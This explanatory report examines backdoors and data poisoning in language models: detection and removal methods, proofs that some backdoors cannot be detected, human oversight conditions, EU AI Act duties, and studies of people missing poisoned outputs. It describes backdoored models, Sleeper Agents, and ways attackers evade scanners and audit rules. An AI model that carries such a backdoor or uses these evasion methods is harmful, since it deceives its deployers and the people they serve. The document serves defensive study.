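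The method's assumptions matter more than these averages. The list of tasks has to include the poisoned one. When the researchers removed it, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. The method also performed worse when the harmless fine-tuning data covered 40 or 100 of the listed tasks instead of 20, because so many tasks had changed that the poisoned one was often left off the shortlist. In 12 models retrained this way, correct reports fell from eight to at most two, but returned to eight with a shortlist of ten tasks. An attacker can also evade the method by rotating between several names for the same thing, so that no single name recurs often enough to be detected.

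The base model must also be clean. If the firm that pretrained the invoice model had planted a backdoor, both models could contain it and the comparison would miss it. The method does not suit the haulage company's problem either, because it covers only tasks with open-ended answers, and the invoice model is meant to repeat the word "pay".

Full access to the weights did not improve the results. Comparing the two models' internal states ranked the poisoned task in the top three for at most 29 of the 108 Llama models, while the output-based method did so for 73. The internal comparison did better only when the tester also had clean models fine-tuned on the same task, which testers rarely have in practice.

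Sun and colleagues also ran Microsoft's scanner on 18 models with task-level poisoning. It flagged none of them, as expected of a tool that looks for triggers. Testers need both methods to cover both attacks.

### Trying to remove a backdoor

Training away any possible backdoor would be simpler than finding it first. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this works in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They built models that behaved well until a trigger appeared, then either repeated a hostile sentence or wrote insecure code. As Bullwinkel and colleagues recount, the backdoors survived fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect, probably because the models learned to recognise their real triggers more precisely and stopped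 reacting to anything else.

The result fits the earlier account of training, since safety training without the trigger hardly changes what the model has learned to do when the trigger is present. But Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors deliberately and thoroughly, and later experiments show that backdoors vary widely in how well they survive further training. Sanderson and colleagues, for instance, found that training on clean ratings almost erased a backdoor planted in sample answers.

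Kim and Lee found both outcomes in the same model, Llama2-7B. They poisoned 20 per cent of its fine-tuning data so that a trigger made it abusive, then tried two remedies, each with 128 clean examples.

| Trigger | No remedy (per cent) | Clean fine-tuning (per cent) | Kim and Lee's method (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 83.5 | 80.3 | 0.9 |
| Fixed sentence | 96.3 | 91.3 | 0.5 |
| Sentence structure | 96.3 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
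| Another model's writing style | 83.5 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

One way to remove an unknown backdoor is for the developer to plant some harmless ones alongside it, with known triggers that make the model output strings of random words. This is meant to make the model represent all its backdoors in a similar way. The developer then trains the model to answer normally when the known triggers appear, which also disables the attacker's backdoor.

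The method made a larger model, Qwen3-8B, between 1 and 6 percentage points less accurate on ordinary requests than the same poisoned model without it. As tested, it also requires control of the training run that introduces the poison. The haulage company could use it while fine-tuning on its invoices, but the tests used a 20 per cent poisoning rate, 40 times the contractor's, and weaker poison might behave differently.

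Other work is promising but less settled. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a form of adversarial training that disturbs a model's activations instead of its inputs improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* starts from the view that existing safety training largely fails, and trains the poisoned model to state its own trigger, which the developer can train against. However, when Halloran and Bhatt tested a recent defence that changes the fine-tuning procedure to disrupt backdoors, the average attack success rate was still 68.6 per cent.

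Even the successful removal of a backdoor is hard to confirm. Researchers in these studies could measure what was left because they knew the triggers, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger sees normal behaviour both before and after the removal.

### What mathematics rules out

Better tools may find more backdoors, but there is a limit to what any tool can guarantee. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for two levels of access to a model in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

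A tester who can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs may be unable to detect tampering. An attacker can take any trained classifier and add a component that overrides its answer whenever tiny changes to the input encode a valid digital signature. Only the attacker has the private key needed to produce such an input. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if secure digital signatures exist, no tester with a realistic amount of computing power can find an input on which the original and altered models disagree, even if the tester can query both.

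A tester who reads the weights might notice the extra component. The proof that tampering can be hidden from such a tester covers only some simple kinds of model, such as random Fourier features, in which training adjusts a final layer on top of a layer of random numbers. A dishonest trainer draws those random numbers from a doctored distribution and then trains normally. Even with all the weights and the training data, a tester can't feasibly tell the result from an honestly trained model. This assumes that continuous learning with errors, a problem from cryptography, is as hard as experts believe. The proof for a simple network with one hidden layer relies on a different hardness assumption.

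Large language models are far more complicated than the models in the proof for full access, so that proof does not show that their backdoors can escape every inspection of the weights. Neither proof contradicts Microsoft's results, since the scanner's targets were backdoors made by ordinary fine-tuning, with no attempt at cryptographic concealment. If its assumptions hold, the theorem does rule out a test based on queries alone that could certify any model as free of backdoors. Hashes are unaffected because they compare files, not behaviour.

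### The risk that remains at release

How much a clean scan reduces the risk depends on which backdoors the scanner can find. Suppose one downloaded model in 1,000 has a backdoor. If every backdoor were of the type that Microsoft's scanner caught in 36 of 41 cases, a clean result would lower the risk to about one in 8,200. If half were of types it can't detect, the risk would fall only to about one in 1,800. Nobody knows how common backdoors are in downloaded models or how many are of each type, so developers can't reliably calculate the remaining risk.

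The NSA guidance advises organisations to consider requiring suppliers of datasets and models to certify formally that their systems are free from known compromised data. Because this covers only known compromised data, a supplier that had never looked for poisoned data could sign in good faith. Buyers should also ask what checks the supplier made.

The supplier's certificate doesn't cover the haulage company's own invoices, so somebody at the company must accept the remaining risk. The finance director is the obvious person because they can withdraw the model. A useful release record would include the hashes of the dataset and weights, the test results, the number of labels staff checked against orders, and the kinds of backdoor that no check covered. The director's signature would show that a named person knew of these gaps and decided to release the model. This approval would apply only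 to that version, because the guidance calls for fresh verification whenever new data or user feedback enters the model.

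## What human oversight needs, and what rules require

When the finance director signs the release record, the company is relying on its staff to catch whatever the checks missed. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, asked what people in that position need. They took the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argued that an overseer can do this only with all of the following:

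- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know what would reduce it
- causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what happens as a result
- self-control, the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it out
- fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer wants to reduce the risk and weighs it sensibly against other interests.

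### A poisoned triage model

Suppose a hospital's emergency department buys a model that reads each arriving patient's notes and gives an urgency score from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can wait). Someone poisoned its training data, so it gives a 4 to patients who have hit their heads while taking blood thinners. Such patients can look well on arrival while bleeding slowly inside the skull. They are 2 of the 200 people who arrive each day, so scoring all of them wrongly lowers the model's overall accuracy by only one percentage point. A triage nurse sees each score and can change it.

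The nurse only needs to recognise that a 4 is wrong for this patient, not that someone poisoned the model, because Sterz and colleagues require only sufficient knowledge. An experienced nurse who saw the list of medicines would probably recognise the error. If the screen shows only the score and a short summary that leaves out the blood thinner, the same nurse has little reason to object. People who see a score first also tend to notice the facts that agree with it, so one option is to withhold the output until the overseer has formed a view.

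A busy hospital might prefer to have nurses review only the doubtful scores. Sterz and colleagues describe one such scheme, conformal prediction, in which the model gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has a single answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise a person chooses from the set, which has improved accuracy on some tasks. If the model is poisoned, however, the patients who most need a nurse's review might not get it. The probability is an average over all patients, so a 95 per cent guarantee allows ten wrong answers a day among 200, and both head injuries could be among those ten. No nurse would review those two scores if the model gave a single answer for each.

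The nurse lacks causal power if they change the 4 to a 2 but the bed-allocation software still reads the model's original score. Sterz and colleagues call a control that only seems to make a difference, such as this one or a broken stop button, a pseudo-option. An unattractive option still counts as a real one. A nurse who could stop the model only by sending the whole department back to paper on a Saturday night would have causal power, but might well hesitate to use it.

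Exhaustion and boredom can both take away self-control. At the end of a twelve-hour shift in which every score looked right, a nurse may click through the next one without reading it. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to pay less attention to a reliable system, and a long run without bad results can turn this inattention into what earlier researchers called learned carelessness. A poisoned model is more dangerous in this respect than an obviously bad one, because it is right about nearly everybody.

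A hospital's targets and rules can also undermine a nurse's good intentions. If managers judge the nurse on waiting times, each patient the nurse moves up to a 2 makes the targets harder to meet. Requiring a written report for each override could make the nurse more careful, or could discourage them from changing a doubtful score. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that interface designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

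One person has to meet all of these conditions. Suppose ten nurses share the shifts and the model mis-scores 14 head injuries a week. Each nurse corrects one or two and has no reason to suspect a pattern. The nurses can't withdraw the model. The medical director can, but sees only a monthly accuracy figure, so the model stays in use. The hospital could fix this by having one person review all the overrides together and giving that person authority to suspend the model.

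One weakness of the definition is that it requires "sufficient" power and knowledge without stating how much is enough. Sterz and colleagues defend this as deliberate, since a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different kinds of control, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. This is reasonable, although it means a hospital can use the conditions to find faults in its oversight but not to prove that the oversight works.

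Sterz and colleagues adopt an account on which a person with knowledge, power and self-control is also morally responsible for the outcome. On this account, a nurse who could not see the medicines list would not be to blame for the missed bleed. People seem to judge their own position similarly. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which overseers who had no meaningful choice before a drone crashed felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. Employers and courts may judge differently, and Sterz and colleagues caution against treating their definition as a legal one.

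### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires human oversight of the systems it classifies as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage but not the payment of suppliers' invoices, so most of the requirements described below would not apply to the haulage company. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it, in this case the hospital.

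Article 14 mainly concerns the provider. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. A backdoor that got past every check before release is a risk of that kind. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

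- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

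For the triage model, a safe state presumably means that nurses go back to scoring patients themselves. This works only if enough nurses are on duty and they are still practiced at scoring.

Sterz and colleagues compared this list with their own conditions and found gaps. Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart in the list, because the law regulates conduct. The list also covers the system's output but not its input, although the input reveals the error in the triage case. They also found it odd that, of many psychological effects, the list mentions only automation bias. The duty on that point is weak anyway, since a nurse can know about the bias and still have it.

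The article sets a minimum number of overseers only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and deals with errors and faults separately from attacks. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning and model poisoning. The Act uses "model poisoning" to mean tampering with pretrained components used in training. More generally, the system must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter it. It is less clear how this wording applies to someone like the haulage company's contractor, who had permission to add data. *Robustness and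 Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in this article and in Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. Since no available test can rule out a backdoor, compliance will probably depend on whether the provider's measures were reasonable.

Article 26, as adopted in 2024 and reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets out the hospital's own duties as a deployer. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, they must inform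 the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

Deployers must keep the system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months could be too short if the model has been poisoned. If staff first notice the pattern of missed head injuries in September, they will want to find the patients the model mis-scored in January, but a hospital that keeps logs for only six months will have deleted those records.

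### When the duties start

None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect for listed uses such as triage on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For systems that are high-risk because other EU laws regulate the product, as with many medical devices, it postponed the date by a year, to 2 August 2028. A triage model could belong to both groups, so its provider would be wise to plan for the earlier date.

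Some systems may be exempt for longer. If a provider puts a model on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, and later copies of the same design are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private hospital, however, could keep using a triage model bought in 2026 with no fixed deadline for compliance. Whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change will be important, because retraining can also introduce new poisoned data.

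EU legislators justified the delay partly by the lack of harmonised standards, the technical documents that spell out how to meet the Act. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply. Sterz and colleagues described work on the standards as at an early stage in 2024, and in July 2026 the legislators still listed the late standards as an obstacle, along with the slow appointment of national authorities. They called on the Commission to have supporting measures in place in time, and the guidelines it must issue will cover all three articles. Even once a standard is finished, a court could decide that oversight which followed it was not effective, and Sterz and colleagues think the vagueness of Article 14 makes this a real possibility.

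A related duty already applies, and would also cover the haulage company if it operates in the EU. Since February 2025, providers and deployers of AI systems have had to address their staff's AI literacy. The rule originally required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Since the Omnibus, they have only had to take measures that support its development, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

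### Guidance that advises

Outside the AI Act, most official texts on oversight are voluntary. The UK government's code of practice for the cyber security of AI, from January 2025, has 13 principles, one of which is to enable human responsibility for AI systems. It recommends that developers make outputs easy for the people responsible to assess. Under a stricter provision, organisations that count human oversight as a control against a risk must design, verify and maintain the technical measures that make the oversight work. Article 14 of the AI Act has no equally direct instruction to verify such measures. The European standards body ETSI has since turned the code into a European standard, EN 304 223, which keeps the same principles. Following the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

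In December 2025, cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia and several partner countries issued joint principles for AI in operational technology, the systems that run machinery in places such as power stations and waterworks. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety and not to let language models make safety decisions. They also warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills to run a plant by hand. The hospital would face the same difficulty if it had to stop its triage model.

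Singapore's governance framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, advises organisations to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval and to check periodically that this oversight still works.

| Text | Force in October 2026 | What it expects of human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law, but not yet applicable | Systems that people can oversee, and competent people to do it |
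| AI Act, Article 4 | Law, applicable now | Measures to support staff's AI literacy |
| UK code of practice | Voluntary | Verified technical measures wherever oversight is a risk control |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard | The same principle as the UK code |
| Joint principles for operational technology | Advice | People who remain responsible for safety |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Advice | Human approval of chosen actions, with regular checks |

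### Can a duty to oversee do harm?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies from around the world, including laws and guidance documents, and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms. Most of the research he reviewed suggests that people can't do this reliably. Automation bias, for example, persists after training and after explicit instructions to check the machine.

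If Green is right, a rule that requires oversight reassures people without protecting them, and officials may adopt an algorithm that they would otherwise have rejected. One of his examples is a 2016 judgment of the Wisconsin Supreme Court on COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court allowed judges to consult the score as long as they used their own discretion, and it upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this contradictory because there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and if it does change sentences, the court should have examined whether it was good enough to do so.

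He also argues that these rules move blame from the people who chose a system to the people who operate it. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the human investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. An inquiry at the hospital would shift blame in the same way if it examined why the nurse accepted a 4 but not why the provider had trained the model on unchecked data. By Sterz and colleagues' definition, such an inquiry could blame someone who was not responsible.

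Some practitioners share part of this concern. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one practitioner complains that too many people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once a human is looking at it.

Green proposes that a government agency justify in writing its decision to use an algorithm at all, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and then obtain public approval. The evidence would come from experiments, first with lay people and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring after adoption. Until the agency has this evidence, he would have everyone presume that the oversight is ineffective.

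Green's argument applies less well to a poisoned model. He mainly discusses algorithms with known faults, and he advises improving them or no longer using them. A hospital can't follow that advice for a backdoor it doesn't know about, and a poisoned triage model could pass the evaluation he recommends just as it passed the provider's tests. The case for having somebody watch the outputs is therefore stronger than in Green's examples, although the hospital would still need to find out whether the watching works.

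Sterz and colleagues respond to critics such as Green that the evidence on oversight is mixed, since operators have caught automated errors in some studies. They warn against either dismissing oversight or writing it into law before it is clear what oversight needs. Their conditions for effective oversight could explain why it failed in a particular study, but testing is still needed.

A rule that required human oversight only where someone has shown that it works could accommodate both positions, and is close to what Green proposes. The hospital could give its nurses simulated patients, some with deliberately wrong scores, and count how many of the wrong scores they corrected. If they corrected few, the hospital could not list the nurses as a safeguard. A provider might treat a poor result as permission to run the model with nobody watching. Green's proposal guards against this for decisions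 that need a lot of human judgement, such as triage, because people would make those decisions without the algorithm unless research showed that it helped.

Such a test would show only that nurses can catch the kinds of error the testers thought of, and whoever poisoned the model may have introduced a different kind. It would still be better evidence than a job description that names the nurse as overseer. Article 14 does not expressly require such a test, but a court deciding whether people could "effectively" oversee the triage model might well ask to see the results of one.

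## People reviewing outputs

A reviewer can catch a bad output only if they see it and recognise it as bad. A clerk at a haulage company may see every invoice but not notice a false one. An auditor who checks a few payments in depth would probably notice a false one, but most false payments never reach the auditor.

### The chance of catching one

Let p be the share of a model's outputs that are bad, d the chance that a reviewer recognises a bad output, and n the number of randomly chosen outputs that people review. Each review catches a bad output with probability pd, so all n reviews fail with probability (1 − pd)^n. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

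1 − (1 − pd)^n

Catching even one bad output can help a lot, because a reviewer who recognises a false invoice can stop the model and look for others like it.

Suppose one output in 100,000 is bad and staff review 10,000 outputs. Even if they recognise every bad output they see (d = 1), the chance of catching at least one is about 9.5 per cent, because the sample probably doesn't contain any. If they recognise three in ten (d = 0.3), the chance is about 3 per cent.

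For a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one bad output, (1 − pd)^n must equal 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − pd). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − pd) is about −pd when pd is small, n is roughly 3/(pd). In the example, that means 300,000 reviews by people who never miss a bad output, or a million by people who recognise three in ten.

The haulage company's numbers are less extreme. One invoice in 12,000 has the contractor's mark, so at 600 invoices a day the company would receive 12 marked invoices in a year of 240 working days. An auditor who checks 30 invoices a day would check 7,200 in that time. The chance of catching at least one marked invoice is about 45 per cent if d = 1 and 16 per cent if d = 0.3.

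The formula assumes that each review is an independent chance to catch the error, which is often untrue. A nurse who doesn't know that head injuries are dangerous for patients on blood thinners will miss the triage model's error every time. If three nurses in ten would always recognise the error and the rest never would, a hospital with one reviewer has at most a 30 per cent chance of catching it, however many scores that person checks. With four reviewers, the limit rises to 76 per cent.

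### Choosing which outputs to review

Reviewers can also choose outputs by what is at stake or how unusual they look. If a rule selects a fraction f of all outputs and a fraction c of the bad ones, the share of bad outputs among those selected is pc/f, where p is the share of bad outputs overall. In the formula, pc/f then replaces p.

Suppose the auditor checks only the largest 5 per cent of invoices, and half of the marked invoices are that large. Marked invoices are then ten times as common among those the auditor checks. With the same 7,200 checks a year, the chance of catching at least one rises from 45 to 99.8 per cent if d = 1, and from 16 to 83 per cent if d = 0.3. Any payments the auditor stops will also be among the largest.

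But an attacker who learns the rule can keep every false invoice just below the limit, so that c is zero and the auditor never sees one. Selecting cases where the model seems unsure has a similar weakness, because a backdoored model can be as confident about a marked invoice as about any other.

Choosing part of the sample at random therefore makes sense. If ten of the auditor's 30 daily checks were random, those ten alone would give about an 18 per cent chance of finding a marked invoice each year when d = 1, whatever the attacker knew about the rule.

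### Developers with a poisoned coding assistant

The values of d above are invented, but *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) measured something close to d for programmers. It treated the developer as the last safeguard against a coding assistant whose poisoning nobody had detected.

The study began with an online survey of 238 people. Of these, 214 were students, though most respondents had done some paid programming. The survey distinguished completion tools, which suggest the next piece of code as the developer types, from generation tools, which write a block of code from a description in English. About half of the respondents said they often or always trusted completion tools, compared with 12 per cent for generation tools. The comparison is slightly imprecise because IntelliSense, the completion tool most respondents named, has long worked largely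 without AI.

Respondents mostly judged the tools by whether the code worked, and only three mentioned security as a reason for distrust. People with security experience trusted the tools more than others did. In a short quiz with two code samples, only 8.4 per cent of all respondents found the flaws in both. When the researchers later asked by email about poisoning attacks, 91.9 per cent of those who replied were unfamiliar with them.

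For the laboratory study, Oh and colleagues recruited 30 professional developers from three companies, with ten years of programming experience on average. They fine-tuned an open model with about 6 billion weights to suggest insecure code when a request contained an ordinary technical term that suited the task. Ten developers used this model as a completion tool, ten used it as a generation tool, and ten had no AI tool. The researchers did not tell them about the poisoning. Each developer had three tasks:

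- encrypt users' social security numbers, for which the poisoned model suggested a fixed key and a weak encryption mode
- fetch student records from a database, for which it suggested a query that lets an outsider insert database commands
- look up the internet address of a domain name, for which it suggested code that lets an outsider run commands on the machine.

The table shows the percentage of developers whose finished code had each flaw. The figures in brackets are the percentages who had the flaw because they accepted the poisoned suggestion.

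| Flaw | Generation tool | Completion tool | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100 (90) | 80 (40) | 44 |
| Weak encryption mode | 80 (80) | 30 (30) | 11 |
| Open to database commands | 90 (90) | 80 (30) | 90 |
| Open to system commands | 70 (70) | 50 (30) | 20 |

Developers with the generation tool accepted the poisoned suggestion in 33 of 40 possible cases, compared with 13 of 40 for the completion tool. However, accepting poisoned code did not always make the result worse, since nine of the ten developers without an AI tool left the same security hole in their database query. The poisoning did the most damage on tasks that developers would usually have got right without a tool, such as the encryption mode.

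In only three of the seven cases in which the generation group avoided the poison did someone correct an insecure suggestion. Three others came from one developer, who declined the suggestions because he wasn't sure the tool worked. In the remaining case, a developer wrote her own code without consulting the tool. If d were 3/40, a company with one bad output in 100,000 would need about 4 million reviews for a 95 per cent chance of catching one. The estimate is crude because these developers were trying to finish a program, not inspect someone else's.

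The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Oh and colleagues report a highly significant difference between the three groups, but their test treats 118 results from 30 people as independent. The difference on any single flaw could be due to chance. For example, seven developers in one group and two in another left their code open to system commands.

How the developers worked helps explain the results. Those with the generation tool typically asked for a whole block of code, skimmed it, ran it, and submitted it if the output looked right. Those with the completion tool usually began by searching the web for an example. If they pasted it in, the poisoned model had no chance to make a suggestion, and if they typed it out, they already knew what they wanted to write. The completion tool had more influence when something went wrong. One developer had chosen a secure encryption mode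 but accepted the tool's suggestion of a weak one while trying to fix an unrelated error.

Twelve of the 30 developers worked in cybersecurity, and this did not clearly help them. None of the eight who had an AI tool used a secure key, while two of the 12 other developers with a tool did. With the completion tool, all six non-specialists chose a secure encryption mode, but only one of the four specialists did. The specialists did better on system commands with the generation tool, where two of four avoided the flaw, compared with one of six non-specialists. In interviews, most specialists recognised the security issues in general, but they didn't know good cryptographic practice and had focused on getting the code to work in time. The groups are far too small to show that specialists are worse.

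The study is old for this field. Its model was small even by 2023 standards and suggested code short enough for a person to read in full, whereas current agents can write and run whole programs. The tasks were also unrelated to the participants' real jobs, and no colleague or scanning program checked the code afterwards, as one would at many companies.

### Newer studies of developers and agents

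More recent studies of developers have mostly used ordinary assistants. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, gave 159 developers a web programming task with no AI tool, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. They found no significant difference in security between the groups, but more experienced programmers wrote more secure code. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. None produced a fully secure program either way, although the researchers had told them that their code would be assessed for security. Many did not realise that their code was insecure.

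So an ordinary assistant may not make code less secure, but a poisoned one probably does. Both studies also suggest that developers would miss many flaws, whatever their cause. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), based on interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 engineers, describes assistants' code as plausible and functional but not fully secure unless the developer asks for more security. A planted flaw in such code would look much like an ordinary one.

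*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined 675 security-related changes that AI agents had proposed to real software projects. The changes introduced a small set of recurring weaknesses. Unlike in earlier findings for changes written by people, the quality of a change's description had little effect on whether or how quickly the project accepted it, so reviewers may not have been swayed by fluent descriptions. The records can't be used to calculate d, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws that reviewers should have found.

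*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent successor to the poisoned-assistant experiment, and it covers other kinds of work too. Its 303 participants used AI agents for tasks such as choosing a job candidate, writing a medical report and answering email. The researchers had compromised every agent through its inputs, memory or tools, but not through its training. Each participant did three tasks, and the researchers then asked them whether they had noticed anything unusual.

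Participants who saw only a notice at the start reported noticing something in 8.6 per cent of cases. The figure was 20 per cent with a reminder beside every answer and 25 per cent with an alert that interrupted the task. These figures overstate how often people noticed, because they include those who answered "unsure". Only 2.7 per cent of the notice-only group correctly described what had happened, compared with 17.2 per cent of those who got alerts.

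Some details weaken the comparison. Li and colleagues give two incompatible sets of group sizes, one with about 100 people in each group and the other with 183, 60 and 60. Every task contained an attack, so the study can't show how often people would have reported a problem with an honest agent. The alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, which assumes that something has already detected the problem, so it would not appear for an undetected backdoor.

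Technical professionals did slightly worse than other participants under all three conditions, for example 6.8 against 9.6 per cent with the notice alone. Li and colleagues suggest that experts focus on the quality of the answer and trust how the agent produced it. The gap is small, but it is consistent with the 2023 study, in which security specialists had no clear advantage.

### Doctors and wrong advice

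The most direct measurements of automation bias come from medicine. In these experiments, the researchers inserted the errors or chose advice they knew was wrong. None of the errors came from a poisoned model, but the person reading the advice faced much the same problem.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known experiment, from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

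| Experience of reader | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The correct suggestions probably helped too, so part of each drop in accuracy may come from losing that help rather than from being misled. Even so, very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. A poisoned model could build far more trust than ten correct suggestions do.

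*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice from an AI system even after being told it was unreliable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made participants less accurate than they were without AI.

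Language models add fluent explanations to the advice. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial they ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025 to test how doctors respond to errors in such advice. The 44 doctors had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

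*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

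These averages cover all six cases, including three where the advice had no errors. If the errors did no harm in those three, the adjusted loss in the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the bad advice may have been larger. The trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better with no advice.

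Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, in which researchers looked for signs that doctors were adopting a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying from it wholesale. That analysis did not test any planted errors, so it doesn't show that the doctors would have noticed one.

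Errors were also more common in the experiments than they would be in a real attack. When three of six recommendations are wrong, a doctor has plenty of reason to become suspicious. A backdoor might produce one bad output in many thousands, and people generally miss rare things more often than common ones. However, doctors in practice can also consult colleagues, order further tests and examine the patient.

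### What makes review work better

A reviewer can judge the case before seeing the model's answer. If a nurse scores a patient 2 and the model then gives a 4, software can flag the gap even if the nurse suspects nothing. The developers who searched the web before using a poisoned completion tool did something similar, although the difference between the tools may explain part of their better results. The developer who wrote her own code for one task said that starting with the tool on an earlier task had kept her from considering other solutions.

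A first judgement is of little use if the reviewer then abandons it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed their own ratings of mammograms after seeing an AI system's output. They sometimes changed a rating because the output showed something they had missed, and sometimes because they trusted the system more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was greater trust in the AI. A hospital could record the nurse's first score and have a second person settle any large disagreement with the model. If the nurse and the model differed by two levels on 5 per cent of 200 patients a day without any tampering, the second person would have ten extra decisions to make each day.

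Reviewers can compare an output with independent reference data. The 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, by the same team as the 2025 trial, tested a version of this with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw a note on ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was an average of three other language models' ratings. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

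That is a useful gain, but the true effect could be quite small, and the trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the note. The other models were also independent of the errors by design. In practice, several models may have learned from the same poisoned web pages, and their agreement would then be weak evidence. A safer reference is a record that no model produced, such as the order behind an invoice, official programming documentation, or a medical database like the one Alber and colleagues used to screen answers. An explanation from the model itself is not an independent reference. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

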